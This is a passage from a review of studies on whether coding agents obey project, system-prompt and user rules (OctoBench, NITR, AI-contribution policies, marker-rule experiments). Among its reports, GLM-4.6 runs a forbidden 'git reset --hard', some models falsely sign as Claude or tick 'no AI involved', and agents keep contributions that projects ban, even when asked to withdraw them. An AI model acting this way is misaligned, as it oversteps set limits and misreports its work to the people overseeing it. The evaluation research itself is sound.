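Recalculating the scores without the zeros for failed verifiers provides only limited evidence that the agents obeyed, because it detects violations only in programs that at least partly work. A program whose server never starts scores zero with or without the verifiers, whatever rules it broke. The comparison therefore provides almost no evidence about Qwen3-235B, which scored close to zero under three rules. It is more informative for Qwen3-Coder-Next. Under three rules, programs that failed a verifier contributed 2.7 of its 48.8 points in Mini-SWE-Agent and 2.4 of its 30.0 points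 in OpenHands. If those programs worked about as well as the rest, roughly 6% and 8% of programs broke a rule. For MiniMax-M2.5, such programs contributed no points in either harness.

The verifiers' leniency is a bigger worry, because every missed violation makes the agents look more compliant than they were. Dente and colleagues argue that missed violations can only make the decay look smaller, since a program that should have received zero keeps its score. That is a good defence of the fall in test scores, but it doesn't address how well the agents obeyed the rules.

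Many agents must have tried to use the database, because test scores fell by 19 points under the database rules. An agent could have satisfied the verifier by importing a PostgreSQL driver and keeping all the data in variables, but its program should then have worked about as well as one with no database rule. Some programs also crashed in database or mapper code, which shows that they called it.

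The same reasoning doesn't work for the mapper. Adding the rule lowered scores by about 1 point on average, which could happen if agents used the mapper competently or if they imported it and then wrote their own SQL, so compliance could be high or mediocre. The architecture rule is an intermediate case. The 9-point drop suggests that agents did reorganise their code, but the verifier doesn't check whether each layer contains the right kind of code.

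Even with these doubts, compliance was probably much better than in ANCHOR. Dente's agents had at most four technology and architecture rules, counting the framework. The prompt included all of them and introduced each with "You MUST". Each rule also determined how the agent began the program, so it would have been hard to overlook.

### Twenty features in existing projects

Programmers rarely build from an empty directory, so Dente and colleagues added a test in existing code. They took five open-source versions of the same blogging site, all with a layered architecture, PostgreSQL and a mapper, and removed features to make 20 tasks. The removals ranged from 161 to 2,604 lines. The prompt contained the specification and one sentence telling the agent to restore the missing feature, such as blog comments. It included no rules about structure, so the agent had to work out the project's conventions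 from the remaining code.

These are the shares of runs that passed every test:

| Model | Mini-SWE-Agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 46.7% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.0% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 16.7% | 13.3% |

Dente and colleagues take this as confirmation that the difficulties aren't limited to building from scratch. The agents did often fail in existing projects too, but the results don't show that the projects' structure was the reason. No version of the tasks removed that structure, and Dente and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate its effect.

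The results also don't measure compliance, because the researchers didn't run the verifiers on these tasks. An agent could have put the SQL for comments straight into a request handler, against the project's design, and still passed. A later section covers whether agents follow architecture instructions in real commits.

### Expectations that nobody states

*Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models meet the unwritten expectations that teams have for new code. Its benchmark, NITR, consists of 21 small C++ projects, each with a change request that describes the behaviour the user wants but doesn't mention design. Every project allows a shortcut that works but would make the code harder to maintain. Hidden tests check the behaviour, and a separate script looks for signs of the shortcut.

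One case concerns a function called `add`, which adds two numbers. Over three steps, the requests ask for it to support `int`, then `float` and `double`, and finally `long long`, which are C++ types for whole and decimal numbers of various sizes. A programmer can write a separate copy of the function for each type. The alternative is a template, a single definition from which the compiler makes a version for whatever type is needed:

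`template <typename T> T add(T a, T b) { return a + b; }`

Of the 23 configurations, 17 wrote separate copies. Their programs passed all the tests but failed the structural check, which allows at most one type-specific copy. The limit exists because each new type would need another copy, whereas the template already covers new types.

It's debatable whether this counts as a failure. Four one-line functions are easy to read, and a reviewer might accept them without comment. A careful programmer would probably have noticed the pattern by the third step and switched to a template, but the models broke no rule they were given.

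Another case, which is less subjective, requires a clean boundary between two modules, where the first hands a packet of data to the second. In 15 of the 23 configurations, the function that hands over the packet also checked it or added information to it, which was the second module's job, but the tests still passed.

Of the 483 outcomes, 64 (13.3%) behaved correctly but had the wrong structure, and 175 passed both checks. So 27% of the 239 changes that worked failed on structure. Both percentages may be too high, because the paper's breakdown by project adds up to only 32 such failures, which would make the second about 15%. The breakdown's counts for individual cases also differ from those in the text.

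The strongest configurations, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex as agents, solved 12 of the 21 cases. Results were worst for dependency control (keeping modules from relying on parts of the program they don't need), where only 2 of 46 attempts succeeded. Many of the other attempts didn't compile or failed the tests, so this figure reflects broken code as well as poor design. The agents could read the projects but not run anything, so they couldn't even check whether their code compiled. Each configuration attempted each case only once.

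Dente's working programs may have an almost perfect record compared with NITR's results partly because agents respect a design when someone states it, and this may well explain some of the gap. However, NITR's structural checks are also much stricter than a search for an import line. Stating a rule is clearly not always enough either, since GPT-5.2 was given the project's rules in Sharma's experiment and still broke some of them. Rerunning the NITR cases with the design expectation written into each request would test directly whether stating it makes the difference.

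Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tests newer models on unstated expectations in real open-source projects. The projects' maintainers wrote the criteria for merging a change, which can include following local conventions, reusing existing code, and fixing a bug everywhere it occurs. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and other changes receive a weighted score. At the launch in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, while Kimi K3 scored 17.7%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 49.1%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1%, as Franzen reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Carbon ran at a lower reasoning setting than Fable, which may explain part of the gap between them. The score also combines bugs with design faults, so either could account for most of the points a model loses.

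## Rules from several sources at once: OctoBench and repository contribution policies

Dente's agents had at most four technology and architecture rules, all in one prompt. In everyday use, an agent may have to follow dozens of rules from several places at once. In January 2026, Ding and colleagues published OctoBench, which tests this. The agents obeyed more than three quarters of the individual rules, but even the best model broke at least one rule in about 72% of its runs.

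### How OctoBench builds and scores its checklists

OctoBench has 217 tasks in 34 environments. Each environment is a packaged repository where an agent can edit files and run commands. Annotators wrote 72 of the tasks, used a model to generate the rest, and checked a sample of the generated ones. The tasks run in three harnesses: Claude Code, Kilo and Droid.

Every task has instructions in the system prompt and the user's request. About 54% also have a context file, 22% a skill file and 15% saved memory. Most tasks also include tool descriptions and reminders from the harness. The annotators kept the instructions in each task consistent, so an agent could in principle obey all of them.

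The checklists are based partly on runs in which an agent using GPT-5.1 attempted each task 16 times while a logger recorded everything it received and did. GPT-5.1 then read each record, proposed yes-or-no checks, and merged the 16 lists into one. Humans and models reviewed the result together. This procedure also captures rules that the harness inserts during a run, but it may miss a conditional rule that GPT-5.1 never triggered.

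The final lists contain 7,098 checks. About 79% concern formats, styles and policies. Most of the others test whether the agent did the job, such as writing the required code or explaining existing code correctly. A low score can therefore come partly from poor work rather than broken rules.

Eight models attempted each task three times. Three judges (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) read the records and decided each check separately. The records included the agent's messages, its tool calls and any visible reasoning. The published scores are averages over the three judges.

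### Many rules obeyed, few perfect runs

Newer models have since replaced all eight, but the gap between the two compliance rates is instructive:

| Model | Per-rule rate | All-rules rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.64% | 28.11% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 83.86% | 18.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.10% | 14.65% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.94% | 14.68% |
| GLM-4.6 | 80.38% | 12.73% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 80.34% | 9.81% |
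| Kimi K2 Thinking | 80.10% | 12.95% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 79.75% | 9.66% |

The all-rules rates are surprisingly high given that the average task has about 33 checks. If Opus passed each check 85.64% of the time and the failures were independent, it would pass all 33 in only 0.6% of runs (0.8564³³), but it passed every check in 28% of runs. Ding and colleagues instead treat the gap between the per-check and all-rules rates as a sign of how fragile agents are over long tasks.

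The average number of applicable checks ranges from 24 in tasks built around the system prompt to 37 in those built around memory, and untriggered conditional checks don't count. This isn't enough to explain the difference, because even 24 independent checks would all pass only 2.4% of the time. Variation in difficulty among the checks within a task doesn't explain it either. For a given average pass rate, unequal rates make a perfect run less likely, since failing one hard check is enough to spoil it.

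The failures must therefore cluster in particular tasks or runs. The two rates also show that the models' imperfect runs were about equally bad, although the models differed in how often they had a perfect run. Opus broke at least one rule in about 72% of its runs, and in those it failed an average of 20% of the checks, or six or seven out of 33. Doubao-Seed-1.8, the weakest model, failed an average of 22% in its imperfect runs.

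As in MultiCodeIF, one likely cause is that a single mistake can make an agent fail several checks. In tasks built around a skill file, separate checks test whether the agent invoked a skill, chose the right one, and followed its steps. An agent that never opens the file fails all three. In Harness-IF, Huang and colleagues corrected for this by keeping one failure and discarding those that depended on it. Ding and colleagues describe no similar correction.

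The scores are less certain than the ranking. In its announcement of the benchmark, MiniMax (2026) reported all-rules rates of 36.2% for Opus and 26.1% for MiniMax-M2.1. These rates, and those for Sonnet and Gemini, are about 8 points higher than in the paper, and the announcement doesn't explain why. MiniMax also makes two of the tested models and employs several of the researchers. Still, all three judges put Opus first and MiniMax-M2.1 second.

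### Models, harnesses and instruction sources

The choice of model changed the per-rule rate by only 6 points, but the all-rules rate by 18. Opus followed every rule in nearly three times as many runs as Doubao, a difference that a team could miss if it looked only at the per-rule rate.

The source of the instruction also matters. These are the average per-rule rates of the eight models in two of the harnesses:

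| Source of the instruction | Kilo | Droid |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders from the harness | 96.0% | 94.0% |
| Context file (AGENTS.md) | 95.6% | 96.3% |
| Tool descriptions | 89.8% | 89.2% |
| Saved memory | 89.2% | no such tasks |
| System prompt | 84.3% | 89.2% |
| User's request | 80.5% | 90.8% |

Agents obeyed the context file very well, and better than they obeyed the system prompt or the user. However, the user's request contains the task itself, so its checks are probably harder to pass. The annotators also made OctoBench's system prompts deliberately difficult by filling them with rules that agents were known to break.

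Skill files appear only in the Claude Code tasks, where they were the hardest source of rules to follow. Opus passed every skill check in 58.45% of the relevant tasks and MiniMax-M2.1 in 12.33%. Unlike with a context file, the agent usually has to recognise that a skill applies before it can follow the rules inside.

Huang and colleagues also found higher compliance with context files (79.1%) than with system prompts (73.6%) in their twelve newer models. Skill descriptions scored 78.6%. Neither benchmark shows that the source caused these differences, since each source carried different rules. In Harness-IF, for example, user requests scored 54.5%, but every rule in them opposed a default.

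Ding and colleagues also call the harness a major source of variation, but they ran different tasks in each harness. Opus had an all-rules rate of 20.00% in Kilo and 40.17% in Droid, while Sonnet fell from 16.71% in Claude Code to 4.44% in Kilo. The overall averages fit the harness averages only if about 177 tasks ran in Claude Code, 27 in Kilo and 13 in Droid. With 13 tasks, the result of a single task can change Droid's rate by almost 8 points.

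The harnesses rank differently on the two compliance rates. All eight models obeyed a larger share of rules in Droid than in Claude Code, yet seven of the eight had fewer perfect runs there. Failures in Claude Code may have been concentrated in the skill tasks, leaving more of the other tasks without any, while failures in Droid were spread more evenly. Separating the effect of the harness from that of the tasks would require running the same tasks in all three harnesses.

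### Longer interactions and longer lists

For most models, the all-rules rate fell as the interaction grew longer, but Opus kept its rate up. Ding and colleagues attribute the decline to "context fatigue", but they didn't vary the length of a task while keeping the rest of it fixed. Interactions are often long because the task is hard or the agent has already gone wrong. Long interactions also give the agent more opportunities to break a rule and trigger more conditional rules.

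Outside programming, *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of instructions directly, giving seven models from 2025 and earlier between 1 and 20 requirements for a short business text, such as a marketing email. Compliance varied irregularly between 7 and 15 requirements and dropped for nearly all the models beyond 15. Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models followed items early in the list more reliably, while Claude, Gemini and Mixtral did better on later ones.

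Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models with up to 12 constraints and checked every constraint with a program. Once there were seven constraints, the strongest model satisfied all of them less than half the time. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three or fewer. Planning before answering didn't help, and allowing five attempts or a round of self-correction delayed the decline by only one or two constraints.

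Vasileva describes this as a phase transition, but the all-rules rate can fall steeply while each rule becomes hardly any more difficult to follow, as in SWE-IF. If failures were independent, a constant per-rule rate of 90.6% would bring the all-rules rate down to about 50% at seven constraints. Much longer lists may reduce compliance with each rule. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes an earlier test with 10 to 500 required keywords, in which the strongest models held steady up to a point and then declined more sharply. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes a test of five models in which answers without any violation had practically disappeared by 80 rules.

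These numbers can't be used to set a maximum length for a context file. OctoBench's agents had a perfect run more often with 33 checks than many of Vasileva's models would with 12 constraints, probably because many of OctoBench's checks require things that agents do anyway. The number of rules that oppose an agent's default behavior is likely to matter more than the total number of rules.

### Feedback after a failed run

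Ding and colleagues also tested whether agents could correct themselves. They took tasks from Claude Code in which a model had failed some checks, turned the failures into explicit instructions, added them to the user's request, and reran the tasks.

| Model | All-rules rate before | All-rules rate after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 21.37% | 38.17% | 16.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 23.53% | 35.29% | 11.8 |
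| MiniMax-M2.1 | 34.11% | 44.19% | 10.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.40% | 45.60% | 7.2 |

After the models were told exactly which checks they had failed, they still broke at least one rule in more than half of the new runs. The per-rule compliance rate rose by only 2 to 6 percentage points.

As in MultiCodeIF's repair experiment, no comparison group tried again without feedback, so some of the gain may come from the second attempt alone. The feedback also moved the rules into the user's request, so it changed their source as well as repeating them.

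Ding and colleagues suggest that Opus gained least because its remaining failures came from deeper faults in reasoning. The data can't establish this because, judging by the percentages, each model had a different set of tasks, and Opus started from the highest score, which left less room for improvement.

### When two sources disagree

Instructions in real projects often conflict. A user may ask an agent to skip tests for one change when the context file requires them for every change. Ding and colleagues built 32 extra cases, each with one contradiction between two sources, and had a judge decide which instruction the agent followed. They did not tell the models which source should take priority.

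| Conflict | Usual winner | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request and project file | User's request | 82% | 67–96% |
| System prompt and project file | System prompt | 76% | 61–94% |
| User's request and system prompt | Neither | 50% | 40–64% for the user |

The agents obeyed project files well when there were no competing instructions, but when the files conflicted with either of the other two sources, every model favored the other source. People may want this, since a user who makes an exception to a project rule usually has a reason, and an agent that refused to skip the tests when asked would be annoying. But a team can't count on its context file to stop an agent from doing something the project forbids when a colleague asks for it.

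Overall, the models followed the user and the system prompt about equally often when the two conflicted, but the results varied widely between rules. When the system prompt banned emoji and the user asked for them, Sonnet, Kimi and GLM-4.6 always obeyed the ban, while MiniMax-M2.1 and Doubao never did. When the system prompt forbade `git reset --hard`, a command that can destroy uncommitted work, and the user asked for it, six of the eight models always refused, including MiniMax-M2.1. Whether a model obeys a rule seems to depend on what the rule protects as well as who wrote it.

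GLM-4.6 never refused. In one run it checked the repository's state and suggested backups, then ran the forbidden command. A judge that looked only for signs of caution might have marked that run as compliant.

The experiment is small, since the percentages for conflicts between the system prompt and the project file are consistent with only six cases run three times each. It also doesn't appear to include runs with the two instructions swapped, so models may have favored the system prompt over a project file because of what the instructions said rather than where they came from.

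Huang and colleagues did swap rules between sources. They gave nine models four pairs of incompatible style rules, put each rule in each source equally often, and used scripts to check which rule the model followed. Of the 916 runs, 889 had a clear outcome. Rules in project files tied exactly with those in system prompts and user requests. Rules in all three beat those in tool descriptions, and rules in skill descriptions came last. Their fitted statistical model implies that a rule in a project file would beat one in a system prompt 52% of the time and one in a skill description 87% of the time.

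This is better evidence about the source itself, but it covers only four style conflicts, and three of the nine models had a different order. It casts doubt on the idea that agents generally rank project files lower. The user's advantage in OctoBench may depend on the particular requests.

The way the harness assembles its text could also determine the outcome of such conflicts. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) separated three things that usually change together: an instruction's position, the type of message that carries it, and its label. They tested 14 open models on 1,080 sets of incompatible instructions, including conflicts over which tool to call and where to write a file, and used a program to score almost 1.9 million replies.

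Among replies that followed one of two conflicting lines, 72% to 95% followed the first when both lines were in the same message, but only 23% to 63% did when the lines were in separate messages. A harness that pastes a context file below its own instructions in one message could therefore make the model less likely to follow the project's rules when they conflict with those instructions, and sending the file separately might reverse this.

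Moving a rule into the system prompt doesn't guarantee compliance either. In the tool and file-writing tasks, when an operator's policy was sent first, every model tested followed it over a conflicting instruction less often if it was a system message than if it was a labelled user message. These were open Qwen and gpt-oss models with at most 122 billion parameters, and most were far smaller than those in the agent benchmarks, so the effect sizes may not carry over.

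Like the models that silently gave up CSS Modules in Tang's experiment, these models rarely mentioned the problem. At most 2.92% of replies to a two-way conflict pointed it out or hedged. An explicit request may change that. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) recommends adding a sentence to the user's own instruction file that tells the agent to follow the existing code when the documentation disagrees with it and to report each inconsistency. With this sentence, two coding agents reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs, though this result doesn't account for conflicts they missed. The next section covers McMillan's test of a contradiction between two context files.

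### Policies on AI contributions

Some open-source projects have rules about AI contributions. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) collected 455 such rules from 102 communities. These rules govern how someone prepares and submits a change, not how the code is built, but they reach an agent through the same files as coding rules. The study sorts them into four types by what they require: declining to contribute because the project bans AI contributions, disclosing AI use, running certain checks before submitting, and handing a particular step to a human.

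The experiment used 106 issues from 49 repositories. Each agent received a simple bug to fix, in a copy of the repository from before the real fix, and had to commit its change and write the description for a pull request (a proposal to merge the change into the project). It worked under one of these conditions:

- **Unaided:** the repository as a contributor's agent would find it.
- **Reminder:** a sentence in AGENTS.md that AI-assisted contributions must follow the project's AI policy.
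- **Quotation:** the rule itself, copied into AGENTS.md.
- **Feedback:** after an unaided run that broke the rule, one message that named the rule and asked the agent to correct its submission.

Scripts settled whatever they could, such as whether a required check had run, and a language model judged the rest with evidence from the record. The results without a reminder were:

| Rule and condition | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, OpenCode | GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex | GPT-5.5, Codex | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code |
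|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose AI, unaided | 23% | 17% | 40% | 37% |
| Disclose AI, quotation | 20% | 60% | 76% | 77% |
| Disclose AI, feedback | 81% | 55% | 96% | 97% |
| Run checks, unaided | 54% | 4% | 92% | 42% |
| Run checks, quotation | 46% | 8% | 92% | 42% |
| Run checks, feedback | 97% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Decline, unaided | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Decline, quotation | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
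| Decline, feedback | 13% | 7% | 0% | 23% |
| Hand over, unaided | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hand over, feedback | 33% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The feedback figures include runs that complied from the start. The figures for handing over a step come from only nine or ten runs per agent, so an agent with a true rate of 30% could still score zero.

The unaided agents probably failed because they hadn't read the rules. Excluding rules in files that load automatically, agents opened the relevant policy file in 12 of 347 runs (3.5%). Of 248 violations, 242 happened in runs where the agent never opened the file.

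The unaided successes therefore weren't obedience either. GPT-5.5 ran the required checks in 92% of runs because it normally tests its work, and GPT-5.3-Codex normally doesn't. In the same harness, the two models differed by 88 points on this rule and not at all on the ban, so a benchmark made up only of bans would have shown no effect from the choice of model.

Putting the rule where the agent would see it improved disclosure in three of the four agents but had almost no effect on running checks. Only feedback raised compliance on checks to 90–100%, and GPT-5.3-Codex never disclosed correctly in more than 60% of runs. These results don't support the claim in the paper's introduction that a reminder, a quotation and feedback each raised compliance to 77–97% for disclosure and 90–100% for checks.

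GPT-5.3-Codex ran the checks in 1 of 25 runs without feedback and in all 27 runs where feedback pointed out that it had skipped them. This difference is too large to attribute to a lucky second attempt, unlike the gains in OctoBench, which luck might explain.

Some AI disclosures were inaccurate. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes signed their work as Claude, which the judge counted as a violation. In other runs, the model ticked a box stating that no AI had been involved. Yang and colleagues point out that the harness already has the model's name and could fill it in automatically.

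Agents almost never obeyed the ban on contributions, even when AGENTS.md quoted it. No agent declined in any of the 118 valid unaided runs. With the ban quoted, GPT-5.5 declined in 3 of 30 runs and the other agents never did. Obeying the ban means refusing the user's request to fix the bug, whereas an agent can fix the bug and still add a disclosure. OctoBench's agents also tended to follow the user when a project file disagreed.

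However, priority between sources can't explain the results after feedback. GPT-5.5 was told about the ban in the conversation and asked to withdraw its contribution, but it kept the contribution in all 30 runs. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents follow instructions that extend their work but resist those that undo it. This fits the results, but the experiment doesn't separate undoing work from abandoning the user's goal. Asking an agent to delete one finished part of a change while still fixing the bug would help distinguish the two.

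Agents can refuse in other circumstances, as most of OctoBench's models did when asked to run `git reset --hard`. The system prompt prohibited that one dangerous command in capital letters, and the agent could offer safer ways to reach the same goal, whereas an agent has no alternative to offer when a project bans AI contributions.

Scoring for the ban is also strict. An agent complied only if it declined and cited the policy as its reason, so one that prepared the fix but warned the user about the ban would apparently have failed. Many users might prefer the warning, since they could still decide not to submit the change, but it helps the project only if the user acts on it. Yang and colleagues therefore advise projects to enforce bans outside the agent, for example with a required human review or an automatic check that blocks the merge.

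## One marker rule in thousands of agent sessions: file layout, wording and session length

Unlike OctoBench, two studies from 2026 used a single rule throughout, so differences between rules can't affect their results. The agent must put a fixed comment, `// @tracked` in TypeScript or `# @tracked` in Python, at the start of every function it writes or changes. A script can check this without a judge. McMillan also ran 200 sessions without the rule, and none of the 1,669 functions the agents produced had the comment, so agents don't comply by accident.

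### Four changes to the file layout

In May 2026, McMillan published the results of 1,650 Claude Code sessions. In 1,200 of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked on a small open-source website template. The rest used a larger project or a different Claude model. Before each session, a script reset the repository and inserted the context files for that condition. The rule was always in CLAUDE.md, which presented it as a requirement of an internal code-audit system. Only its surroundings changed:

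| Feature | Versions tested | Share of functions marked |
|---|---|---|
| Length of CLAUDE.md | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule | Top, one quarter down, middle, three quarters down, bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of context files | One, two and four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradiction in a second file | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

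None of these features had a statistically detectable effect, and neither did the three combinations McMillan tested. Because failing to detect an effect doesn't show that there is none, McMillan also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. These favoured "no effect" by about 10 to 1 for file length and 19 to 1 for the contradiction. The ratios depend on how large an effect one expects beforehand, but they stayed above 4 to 1 under all the assumptions McMillan tried. The file-length calculation tests for a steady rise or fall, so it is weaker evidence against an effect that peaks at intermediate lengths.

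The other two results have no such support. McMillan says the experiment rules out effects above about 6 points for position and number of files, but this misreads the margin of error. The share of functions that agents marked was 5.9 points lower with the rule at the bottom than at the top, with a margin of about 5.9 points either way, so the true loss could be anything from zero to about 12 points. The margin also appears to be calculated as if the functions in a session were independent, which would make it too narrow. Putting an important rule at the top has no downside, and this experiment gives no reason to stop doing it.

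More surprisingly, agents followed the marker rule just as often when a second file, AGENTS.md, contradicted it with an instruction to keep function bodies clean and not add ordinary comments inside them. In OctoBench, by contrast, agents usually followed a user or system prompt over a project file that conflicted with it. McMillan's contradiction was between two project files, and the marker rule was much more specific. An agent could reasonably treat a required audit marker as an exception to a general preference for clean code. Two equally specific rules might give a different result.

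The length result is also limited because McMillan varied how much text surrounded the rule, not how many rules the agent had to apply to each function. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026) cites earlier benchmarks in which compliance declined as instructions accumulated. A team can probably keep a few hundred lines of project background in a file without reducing compliance with its rules, but the result doesn't show that it can safely add a few hundred lines of rules. The position test used a 250-line file of two to three thousand tokens, which is short compared with the texts in which other researchers have found that models overlook material in the middle.

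### Differences between tasks and models

The task mattered far more than the layout. These are the results for Sonnet 4.6 on the website template, averaged over all the layouts:

| Task | Functions per session | Share marked |
|---|---|---|
| Add a button component | 1.2 | 84.4% |
| Add a status-check endpoint | 1.0 | 82.6% |
| Add a login system | 16.0 | 72.7% |
| Build an analytics dashboard | 15.0 | 71.3% |
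| Refactor the sidebar | 17.5 | 45.1% |

The sidebar is the only task that mainly changes existing code. It scored 26 points below the dashboard, although the two involve similar numbers of functions. Perhaps an agent that edits one line of an old function is less likely to treat that function as one it must mark. However, McMillan warns against concluding that rules are harder to follow when modifying code, because the tasks also differ in subject, files and types of function. Testing the idea would require several pairs of tasks that differ only in whether they mainly change existing code.

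Compliance also varied by project. With the same layout, Sonnet 4.6 marked 56.7% of functions on Umami, an analytics application with 663 TypeScript files, and 67.7% on the template.

The comparison between models is harder to interpret. With a single 250-line file and the rule at the top, Sonnet 4.6 marked 67.7% of functions, Opus 4.6 54.9% and Opus 4.7 82.0%. The first two ran in the same version of Claude Code, so their 12.8-point gap is a fair comparison, though on only five tasks. Sonnet's higher rate goes against the usual expectation that the more capable model in a family follows instructions better.

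Opus 4.7 needed a newer version of Claude Code, which also turned on adaptive thinking, a setting that lets the model decide how much to reason before it acts. Its higher score could come from the model, the software or the extra reasoning. McMillan also could not score 18 of Opus 4.7's 100 sessions with a context file, because the model asked a clarifying question instead of writing code. At least 16 of those 18 were among the 40 sessions on the login and sidebar tasks. If the sidebar was as hard for Opus 4.7 as for Sonnet, leaving out many sidebar sessions would raise its average.

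McMillan got a little more evidence about layout by also running the two Opus models with the rule in the middle of the file, a second context file and a contradiction, all at once. Compared with the simple layout, Opus 4.6 scored 2.8 points higher and Opus 4.7 scored 0.8 points lower, but neither difference was significant.

### Omissions within a session

Agents often start by following the rule and then miss some functions. On average, each additional function in a session had 5.6% lower odds of being marked. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If an agent marks its functions 80% of the time, the odds are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. After ten more functions:

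odds = 4 × 0.944¹⁰ ≈ 2.25

probability = 2.25 / (1 + 2.25) ≈ 69%

The real decline is much less regular. The next table applies the same calculation to each of the three longer tasks, with that task's own rate of decline. The last three columns show McMillan's observations for component files, which hold the reusable parts of a web page.

| Task | Change in odds per function | 80% after ten more functions | Functions 1–3 | Functions 4–15 | Functions 16–23 |
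|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login system | +0.5% (not significant) | 81% | 90% | 55% | 84% |
| Sidebar | −4.5% | 72% | 66% | 35% | 24% |
| Dashboard | −16.9% | 39% | 98% | 66% | 14% |

In the login task, compliance in component files fell and then recovered, so a single rate of change can't describe it. Compliance fell steeply in the dashboard task, and in the sidebar task it started low and fell further. When all the tasks are combined, compliance rises again late in the session, but mostly because more of the late functions are in page and layout files, where agents used the marker reliably throughout.

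The decline in compliance may also come from the order in which agents write functions. If an agent writes a main component first and small helper functions afterwards, and marks the helpers less often, compliance will fall even if session length itself has no effect. McMillan found that the size and type of functions did change over a session, but couldn't determine from the data whether this caused the omissions. The decline was steeper, at about 9% per function, when McMillan numbered functions by their place in the source files instead of by when the agent wrote them. A function's position in the code may therefore matter at least as much as how long the session has run.

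McMillan noticed this pattern in the results and had not planned to test for it. The decline is far too large to be chance, but the account of it is exploratory and needs a new experiment to test it. The decline also appeared for Opus 4.6 (2.9% lower odds per function) and for Sonnet on Umami (6.6% lower).

McMillan also reports that, in sessions with any omission, the first typically came at the fourth function. First omissions would come early even without any decline, though McMillan takes this timing as a sign that much of the decline happens early. Sonnet marked about 62% of functions in the three longer tasks. If that rate were constant, more than half of sessions would have an omission by the second function.

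The agent broke the rule at least once in at least 97% of sessions on the three longer tasks, although it marked most of its functions. Overall, 756 of 1,150 sessions (65.7%) had at least one omission. The two short tasks can account for at most 82 of those sessions, because only 82 of their functions lacked the comment. The other 674 or more must come from the 690 sessions on the longer tasks. After the first omission, the agent still marked 55% of the remaining functions, so it had not abandoned the rule. Even in sessions where the agent explicitly acknowledged the rule, it left 28% of functions unmarked.

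Other studies suggest that compliance often, but not always, declines within a session. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examined a conversational agent that had to keep its replies to two sentences. Early in a session, 82% of replies met the limit, but after the fifteenth turn only 62% did. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes coding agents that stopped following their initial instructions, such as running tests after each edit, in sessions of more than 15 tool calls. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) found that in ordinary long conversations, some models increasingly broke formatting bans but mostly kept making required additions, and one model hardly declined at all. The marker is a required addition, so its decline doesn't fit that pattern neatly.

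Whatever the cause, a check during the session is likely to help more than rearranging the context file. The developers of the terminal agent added short reminders where they were needed. McMillan recommends reminders and automatic checks on the finished code, but tested neither. *TellOnce* (2026) tested automatic checks on a set of user preferences. Agents complied with 55.0% of the applicable preferences when the prompt listed every preference and with 54.0% when it listed only the relevant ones. When a program checked each preference while the agent worked, compliance rose to 70.1%.

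### Four phrasings of the same rule

McMillan never changed the wording of the rule. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, published in November, did the opposite and changed only the wording. They used 86 programming tasks from ten Python repositories whose developers had already written a context file, and added the marker rule as its last line. They compared four phrasings:

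- **Direct:** an instruction to add the comment to every function the agent adds or modifies.
- **With a reason:** the same instruction, plus an explanation that a code-audit system uses the marker to find functions an agent has touched.
- **Conditional:** "If you add or modify a Python function", followed by the instruction.
- **Prohibitive:** "Never add or modify a Python function without the comment", followed by where it goes.

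Each agent attempted every task three times with each phrasing, for a total of 4,128 sessions. A session counted as compliant only if every new or changed function had the comment. Tsuchida and colleagues left out the 284 sessions in which the agent touched no function. These are the shares of compliant sessions:

| Model and harness | Direct | With a reason | Conditional | Prohibitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
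| claude-opus-5, Claude Code | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| claude-sonnet-5, Claude Code | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, qwen-code | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, qwen-code | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The conditional phrasing did significantly worse than the direct one for the first three models. Qwen3-Coder-Next almost never complied, so its results can't show whether wording affects its compliance. Giving a reason made no difference to Opus 5's compliance, lowered Sonnet 5's by 22 points and tripled gpt-oss's. The prohibitive phrasing was by far the worst for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 scored a little higher with it than with the conditional phrasing, but none of Opus 5's differences involving the prohibitive phrasing were significant.

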